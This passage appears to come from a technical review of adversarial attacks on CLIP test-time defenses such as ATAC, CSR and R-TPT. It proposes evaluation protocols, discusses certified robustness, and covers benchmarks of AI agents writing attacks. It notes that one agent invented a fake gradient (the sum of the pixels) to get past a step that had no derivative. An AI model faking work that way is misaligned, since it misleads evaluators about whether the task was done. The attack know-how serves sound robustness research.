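The averages here are calculated from the scores on individual datasets and differ slightly from those printed in the paper. For the lure attack on ATAC, for example, the calculated average is 7.7% and the printed one is 7.2%. The adaptive scores are all multiples of 1/240, so the attacks apparently covered 240 images per dataset.

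Under the avoid attack, 97.6% of images were misclassified on average, which shows that an image can meet both conditions. The lure attack was even more effective and removed almost all of TTC's robustness, although its gradient was crude. In the published algorithm, the attacker's copy of the counterattack takes a step based on the sign of a gradient, so, as with Adam's first step, the attacker learns almost nothing about how that step responds to the pixels.

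Part of the drop may come from a change in settings. The PGD column uses TTC with a counterattack budget of 4/255, while the settings listed for the adaptive attacks have 2/255 for both the counterattack and the test noise. The defended model was weaker than the TTC in the PGD column if it also used these smaller values. If only the attacker's copy of the defense used them, the attack succeeded even though that copy was inaccurate.

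Attackers may not need to know about TTC to defeat it. Nie and colleagues tested TTC on 16 datasets with ViT-B/16, using 50-step PGD and APGD attacks at 4/255 that computed their losses on plain CLIP, without TTC. Averaging their results over the datasets gives 8.5% accuracy under PGD and 0.3% under APGD.

### ATAC's remaining robustness

ATAC changes the embedding and leaves the image alone. It makes five copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction, and compares their embeddings with the original's. For a clean image, the differences point in scattered directions. For an image attacked with PGD, they tend to point the same way, because the flips and rotations all weaken the attack. ATAC measures this agreement as the average cosine between each difference and their mean. If the result exceeds 0.85, ATAC moves the embedding along the mean direction,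 seven times as far as the copies moved on average. (The printed formula has the sign reversed, which would push the embedding away from the copies and is probably a misprint.)

The attacks on ATAC account for its flips, rotations and correction. The attacker replaces the cutoff at an agreement of 0.85 with a smooth curve, so the attacker's copy of the defense applies 12% of the correction at an agreement of 0.80 and 88% at 0.90.

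*ATAC* describes the robustness left after these attacks as nontrivial and better than that of other test-time defenses. It is higher than TTC's, but 7.7% is a high estimate of worst-case accuracy because the attacks took only ten steps. The lure attack also optimized images to trigger the correction, a goal that an attacker could drop if it weakened the attack.

PMG-AFT, an encoder with retrained weights, averages 7.6% accuracy on the same six datasets under ordinary PGD at the same budget. It is a weak benchmark because it was retrained only on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. ATAC's measured robustness is about the same, at 7.7%, but its clean accuracy is much better, 57% compared with 34%. That would be a real advantage if ATAC's robustness did not fall under stronger attacks.

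The paper also treats the attack's longer running time as an advantage for ATAC, because attacking it takes 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 for TTC. That is still very little time, and at the same speed per step, an attack with 1,000 steps would take about a minute per image.

### Why attacked images can score higher than clean ones

ATAC's original scores could have raised suspicion even without an adaptive attack. Across 13 datasets, the defense averaged 60.2% on clean images and 80.9% on images attacked at 4/255. On Country211, where the task is to recognize the country in a photograph, it scored 16.5% on clean images and 65.6% on attacked ones. ATAC must therefore have misclassified at least 49% of the images before the attack and classified them correctly after it.

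This happened because the attacker used the correct label. PGD moves the embedding away from the correct class, so the direction of the attack contains information about that class. ATAC estimates the direction and reverses it. Suppose CLIP mistakes a clean picture of a dog for a cat. The attack pushes the embedding further from "dog", and ATAC's reversal can move it all the way to "dog".

*ATAC* proposes this explanation and tests it with attacks that use the label to different degrees. None of these attacks accounts for the defense. The scores are averages over six datasets, on which ATAC's clean accuracy is about 58%.

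| Attack on plain CLIP | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD that stops at the first error, ε = 4/255 | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| PGD away from the original embedding, without the label, ε = 4/255 | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| PGD toward a chosen wrong class, ε = 4/255 | 0.2% | 35.4% |

The top row cannot be close to the true robust accuracy. ATAC scored 98.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 127.5/255, a budget that lets the attacker move every pixel to the middle of its range and turn every picture into the same gray square. A classifier that always gives that square the same label would be right on only 10% of CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes.

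A targeted attack, which pushes an image toward a particular wrong class, more than halves ATAC's accuracy even though the attacker knows nothing about the defense. The same attack fools undefended CLIP on almost every image, so the test was easy to run. Most papers on CLIP defenses base their main scores on the ordinary untargeted attack, which is unusually favorable to a defense that works by reversing the attack, as ATAC does.

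### Contrastive Spectral Rectification

Nie and colleagues' defense, Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), also benefits from this effect. CSR blurs the image to remove fine detail, then compares the embeddings of the original and blurred versions. Blurring changes a clean image's embedding only a little, but it disrupts most attacks, which depend on fine patterns. If their cosine similarity is below 0.85, CSR changes the pixels in three small steps, each of which moves the embedding closer to that of the blurred image and away from that of the original.

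Averaged over 16 datasets with ViT-B/16, CSR scored 62.9% on clean images, 58.1% under ten-step PGD at 1/255 and 64.4% under 50-step PGD at 4/255. Accuracy was higher under the stronger attack, which had four times the budget. Nie and colleagues note this and offer much the same explanation as *ATAC*, that adversarial images contain information about the decision boundary which the defense can use.

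APGD at 4/255 lowered CSR's average accuracy to 52.4%. Nie and colleagues label this attack AutoAttack, but they ran only its APGD component. On ImageNet, attacks toward a chosen wrong class lowered CSR's accuracy to between 45.0% and 46.9%, compared with about 60% for attacks that pushed the embedding away from the correct class's text. Under the strongest targeted attack, CSR did slightly worse than the retrained encoder FARE, which kept 46.3%. FARE's figure is probably too high as well, because the attack lowered its accuracy by less than two points, which is a sign of a transfer attack, as in Sheng and colleagues' comparison.

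The attack losses that Nie and colleagues write out contain only CLIP's encoders, not CSR's blur, test or correction. Including those steps would take little computation. CSR makes no random choices, so an attacker wouldn't need to average over repeated runs. It processes an attacked image in about 26 milliseconds, so rerunning it at each of 100 attack steps would add less than three seconds per image.

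Nie and colleagues give two reasons why CSR's test should be hard to pass. They found that an attack restricted to smooth changes needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as an attack with fine patterns at 2/255. They also derive that the gradient for keeping the two embeddings similar points against the attack. But the derivation assumes that the attacker's changes consist of fine patterns, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of attack. An attacker also needs only enough smooth changes to keep the similarity above 0.85, and can use fine patterns for the rest. Since plain CLIP fails almost completely at 1/255, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 has room to give up some damage to pass the test.

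A test with recolored images supports this concern. Nie and colleagues attacked CSR by adjusting the color curves of the whole picture, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 3.7%. Blurring doesn't remove the misleading colors, so the blurred image is a poor reference for the correction. The attack doesn't respect the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so this score doesn't measure accuracy at 4/255. It does show that some adversarial images still mislead the model after blurring, and that CSR has no protection against them.

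### How much of this applies to prompts?

TAPT and R-TPT adjust the prompt for every image. Unlike TTC, ATAC and CSR, they don't test whether an image is clean or adversarial, so an attacker can't turn off the defense by making an image look clean.

R-TPT makes a similar assumption in its weighted vote, which treats outlying views as unreliable. *ATAC* argues that misclassified views can also form a tight cluster. If an attack still works after most of the alterations, most views agree on the wrong class, and R-TPT treats them as reliable.

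The lure attack on ATAC suggests that such images are possible. It found pixel changes that still caused an error after ATAC had compared the image with its flipped and rotated copies, possibly because the alterations weaken those changes less, according to the paper. The same approach is a serious threat to R-TPT, which relies mainly on its vote. The attack could be harder to carry out there, because R-TPT uses 64 random views and ATAC uses five fixed ones, but no one seems to have measured how much harder.

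*Beyond False Stability* compares R-TPT, TTC and another defense using attacks on plain CLIP, which it calls the standard white-box setting for test-time defenses. In the same setting, Nie and colleagues' results for R-TPT average 35.4% with 50-step PGD and 30.5% with APGD at 4/255. A better search can therefore lower R-TPT's score even when the attack targets only plain CLIP.

Of the prompt-based methods here, only TAPT has been tested against attacks meant to account for the defense, and those attacks left out the prompt update. TAME, by Wang and colleagues, uses a mixture of prompts, which is another part of the model an attacker has to account for.

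New test-time defenses keep appearing, partly because they don't require retraining CLIP, a benefit that Liu, Chen and colleagues stress for their Directional Bias-Guided Defense. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* that their prompt-based method RITA significantly improves robustness without reducing clean accuracy. ATAC's PGD scores would have supported nearly the same claim, with 80.9% robust accuracy and a loss of 2.4 points on clean images. But little of that robustness remained when ATAC's designers attacked their own defense, using two-thirds of a second of computation per image.

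## What evaluation would show that a prompt defense works?

A good set of attacks can catch the errors that have inflated most published scores for prompt defenses, though no set can prove that a defense is robust. For a fixed prompt, running AutoAttack with the learned prompt in place is nearly enough. If the defense tunes a prompt on each test image, the attack needs to rerun the defense many times, which would take about ten minutes per image for R-TPT.

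### A protocol for fixed prompts

1. State what the attacker knows. The strictest reasonable assumption is that the attacker has CLIP's weights, the learned prompt and the code. Without this step, readers may compare scores from different kinds of attacker, such as those of AdvPT and APT.
2. Compute every gradient with the learned prompt in place, including any vectors inside the image encoder. This catches transfer attacks that pass for white-box attacks, as they did for the prompted vision transformers.
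3. Run all four parts of AutoAttack. The APGD attacks catch errors that PGD misses because of its step size or loss. Square catches misleading gradients, because it uses none. On a dataset with only two classes, APGD-DLR can't run, since its loss contains the third-highest score, and a Carlini–Wagner attack can take its place.
4. Test at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, then keep doubling the budget until accuracy reaches zero. With a large enough budget, the attacker can replace a dog with a cat outright, so a score that stays above zero means the attack is stuck. If the evaluation uses clean images by mistake, as seems to have happened to R-TPT on airplanes, accuracy will be the same at every budget.
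5. Count an image as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack at that budget and at every smaller one. Different attacks miss different images, so AutoAttack's score can be higher than that of a single Carlini–Wagner attack, as it was for the MART-trained prompts.

### Extra steps for prompts tuned on each image

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, excludes models that make random choices or run an optimization during inference. TAPT and R-TPT do both, so their designers can't rely on its standard test. The steps below adapt Croce and colleagues' six recommendations to prompts.

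1. Attack the static model and pass on the highest-loss image, even if the attack failed. This catches clean images that AutoAttack returns as attacked ones. The evaluator should also pass on images that only just fool the static model, since these did more damage to ATAC.
2. Run Square, which needs the model's scores, and RayS, which needs only its labels, on the complete defense. These catch robustness that exists only because the defense spoils the attacker's gradients.
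3. Attack the complete defense, rerunning the prompt update at every step and averaging over random views. This catches robustness that comes from aiming at a prompt the defender has already replaced. The evaluator should try both a frozen new prompt and a stand-in for the optimizer's step, and add steps and draws until accuracy stops falling. Croce and colleagues used 4 draws for one defense, 16 for another and 200 for a third, so no single number suits every method.
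4. Combine the attacks image by image, then score the chosen images on fresh random draws.

The fresh draws in the last step prevent chance errors from counting as successful attacks. This happened in an evaluation of DiffPure, where a single error in several runs counted as a success for the attack. When Croce and colleagues tested Hedge Defense with two attacks and kept the worse result for each image, accuracy fell by another 0.1 to 0.6 points on three models.

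The evaluator can also fix the random draws and reveal them to the attacker to measure how much of the robustness comes from unpredictability. For contrastive reversal, this lowered accuracy only from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness contributed little.

### Controls for the prompt itself

A defense can pass all these tests even if its prompt contributes nothing. The most useful control keeps the same views and the same vote but does not tune the prompt. R-TPT's ablation includes this control, and the vote accounts for most of the gain. On ImageNet and four variants, Sheng and colleagues measured 33.4% robust accuracy with the weighted vote alone and 35.4% with prompt tuning added. Both scores come from attacks on plain CLIP. A fair comparison would attack each version separately, because the best attack on one may not be the best attack on the other.

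For a method like TAPT, which also tunes visual prompts, a second control is to change the prompts randomly by the same amount as tuning does. This would show how much of the benefit comes from a better prompt and how much comes from merely disrupting the attack.

A third control puts the same defense on an encoder that someone has already made robust by adversarial training. Standard CLIP is so fragile that almost any disturbance of the attack produces a large gain. Sheng and colleagues ran R-TPT on the TeCoA encoder at ε = 4/255. The averages here leave out the faulty airplane results:

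| Defense on the TeCoA encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 14.0% |
| Plain vote over views | 32.5% | 22.0% |
| R-TPT | 34.5% | 23.9% |

R-TPT adds about 10 points on the TeCoA encoder, compared with 39 on the standard encoder of the same size. Sheng and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to TeCoA's lower clean accuracy, which caps robust accuracy, and to the harder adversarial images that a robust encoder produces. The plain vote again provides about 80% of the gain.

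Even the 10 points may disappear under a direct attack. In the 2022 study, AID-purifier raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 23.3% to 32.3% when Croce and colleagues transferred attacks from its robust static model. When they attacked the complete defense, accuracy was 18.2%, below the 23.3% without AID-purifier.

### What the full attack costs

R-TPT takes 0.58 seconds per image with 64 views. An attack with 100 steps and 10 random draws per step runs the defense 1,000 times per image, which takes nearly 10 minutes. For 1,000 images, that is about 160 hours on one GPU. This estimate counts only the defense's computation, and the attacker's backward passes through the image encoder could roughly double the total.

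Attacks that use no gradients take even longer. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS would need 97 minutes for one image, or 67 days for 1,000. Random views also make the returned label unreliable near a class boundary, so RayS might have to repeat some queries.

These compute requirements help explain why researchers attack the static model. A 100-step attack on plain CLIP encodes 100 images, while the full attack on R-TPT encodes 64,000. Running the full attack on all 33,546 test images in the eight datasets from Sheng and colleagues' main tests would take 225 days on one GPU, for one encoder at one budget.

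An evaluator can save most of this time by running the fastest attacks first, then running the slower ones only on images that haven't been broken. If transfer attacks and a simple attack on the vote break 60% of 1,000 images, the full attack on the remaining 400 takes 64 hours. This order suits CLIP's test-time defenses because *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* found that basic adaptive attacks broke six of them.

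Attacking a smaller version of the defense also saves time. R-TPT's 16-view version would cut the attack on 1,000 images to 56 hours. The evaluator must then check the results on the full version, or at least check that the smaller version behaves like the full one. Croce and colleagues cut contrastive reversal's batches to fit the test on one GPU, then repeated the original transfer attacks and got scores within a point of the published ones.

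### How many images are enough?

A smaller test set saves the most time, but it adds sampling error. If a defense classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Measured accuracy | 240 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±3.8 points | ±2.6 points | ±1.9 points |
| 50% | ±6.3 points | ±4.4 points | ±3.1 points |

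These margins are small compared with the errors that weak attacks cause. ATAC dropped 72 points under an adaptive attack on about 240 images per dataset, which is too much for sampling error to explain. A strong attack on 500 images is therefore far more informative than a transfer attack on 50,000.

Smaller gains take more images to confirm. Two defenses tested on the same images can be compared more precisely than the table suggests, because only the images where their results differ affect the comparison. If their results differ on 10% of 1,000 images, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 2 points. R-TPT's prompt tuning added 1.5 points to the weighted vote, and confirming that gain at the same 10% rate would take about 1,700 images. The full attack takes nearly ten minutes per image, so it would run for more than 11 days on each version.

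### Certified robustness with learned prompts

Randomized smoothing avoids the search for a stronger attack by proving that no attack below a certain size can work. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and predicts the class that the model chooses most often. If "dog" wins by a wide margin over the noisy copies, a small change to the original can't overturn the result. The certified radius is

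$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share, p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, a dog picture with bounds of 84% and 16% has a radius of about 0.25.

The radius limits the total length of the change (its ℓ2 norm), not the change to each pixel. A 224 by 224 pixel CLIP image has 150,528 color values, so changing each by 1/255 gives a length of √150,528/255, or 1.52. Changing each by 4/255 gives 6.1.

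Models like CLIP do poorly on noisy images, and retraining them on noise takes a lot of data and computation. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues) keeps the model frozen and learns text prompts that work on noisy images. The paper tests this method on CLIP-like medical models. The table shows results on a nine-class dataset of colon tissue. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the prediction is correct and the certified radius is large enough. The few-shot prompt is learned from 16 labeled images per class and then stays fixed. The last column shows results with an added tuning step on each test image.

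| ℓ2 radius | Per-pixel budget covered | Handwritten prompt | Few-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt with test-time tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07/255 | 49.4% | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 20.8% | 52.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 11.0% | 26.4% | 48.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 11.0% | 17.6% | 45.6% |

The handwritten prompt's 11.0% is about what a perfectly robust but useless model would get by giving every image the same label. The fixed few-shot prompt does better, and its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence for each image. But at the largest radius, which covers slightly less than 1/255 per pixel, it certifies only 17.6% of images. Clean accuracy also falls from 81.2% to 50.4% as the noise increases.

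Certification is much quicker than the full attack on R-TPT. Hussein and colleagues trained the prompt in 40 seconds and certified each image in 1.9 seconds, using 10,000 noisy copies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies are enough with little loss. But using fewer copies reduces the largest radius that can be certified. If every copy gets the same label, that radius is about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and only 1.5σ with 100.

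Larger budgets are still impractical to certify. Certifying 4/255 with 10,000 copies would require noise with σ of at least 1.9, but pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

#### Why test-time tuning breaks the certificate

The far better figures in the last column of the table probably aren't valid certificates. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains that the clean and altered images must go through the same smoothed classifier. When the defender tunes the prompt on the test image, an attacker who changes the image also changes the prompt, and therefore the classifier. The radius calculated for the clean image's prompt doesn't cover the new prompt.

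In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) made the same objection to methods that choose the amount of noise separately for each image. The problem may be worse with prompts, because PromptSmooth's tuning step lowers the entropy of the average prediction over noisy copies, which tends to raise p_A, the number that determines the radius.

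A valid certificate has to cover the tuning as well. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, prove one for defenses that look at the image several times, as long as every look has its own noise:

$$R=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Each additional noisy copy of the image that a defense uses reduces the certified radius. PromptSmooth tunes on 100 noisy copies. If these and the copy used for prediction all had the same noise level, the radius would shrink by a factor of √101, or about 10, for the same p_A and p_B. The defender would also have to repeat the tuning for each of the 10,000 noise samples, because p_A now describes tuning and prediction together. TAPT and R-TPT tune on the image without this noise, which corresponds to σ = 0 and a radius of zero.

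Lyu and colleagues applied their theorem to a different kind of adaptation, in which a first noisy view of the image is used to choose which parts to keep. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by at most 1.6 points over ordinary smoothing.

### Can AI agents write the attacks?

Testing these defenses is hard largely because an expert has to design an attack for each one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can design these attacks against image classifiers. The benchmark has 51 defenses with their original research code and 24 that teachers rewrote as clean exercises. The agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must produce altered images within the budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

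In the published version of the paper, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. The best single model on the real defenses, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of them and 79% of the exercises. An earlier version, from March 2025, reported that the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. All of these models date from 2025, so the rates are best read as a minimum for today's agents.

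The March version also describes where the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, and broke 11. One agent handled a step that had no derivative by inventing a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. Carlini and colleagues found that the agent never identified a correct fix when gradients existed but pointed the wrong way. An attack on test-time prompt tuning would face the same problem, because the exact gradient through Adam's first step omits most of the image's effect on the prompt.

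Newer agents have also improved on attack algorithms that people designed. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agent-written attacks on language models beat more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that defenses should, at a minimum, be tested against automated attacks of this kind.

Running an agent costs between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, according to the March version, so the designers of a new prompt defense could easily include such a test. They should check the resulting images with a separate program that confirms they stay within the perturbation budget and reruns the defense on fresh random draws. An image that passes this check and still fools the model shows a real failure of the defense, however the agent found it. Finding no such image is only weak evidence of robustness, because most of the real defenses that the 2025 agents failed to break may still have been breakable.
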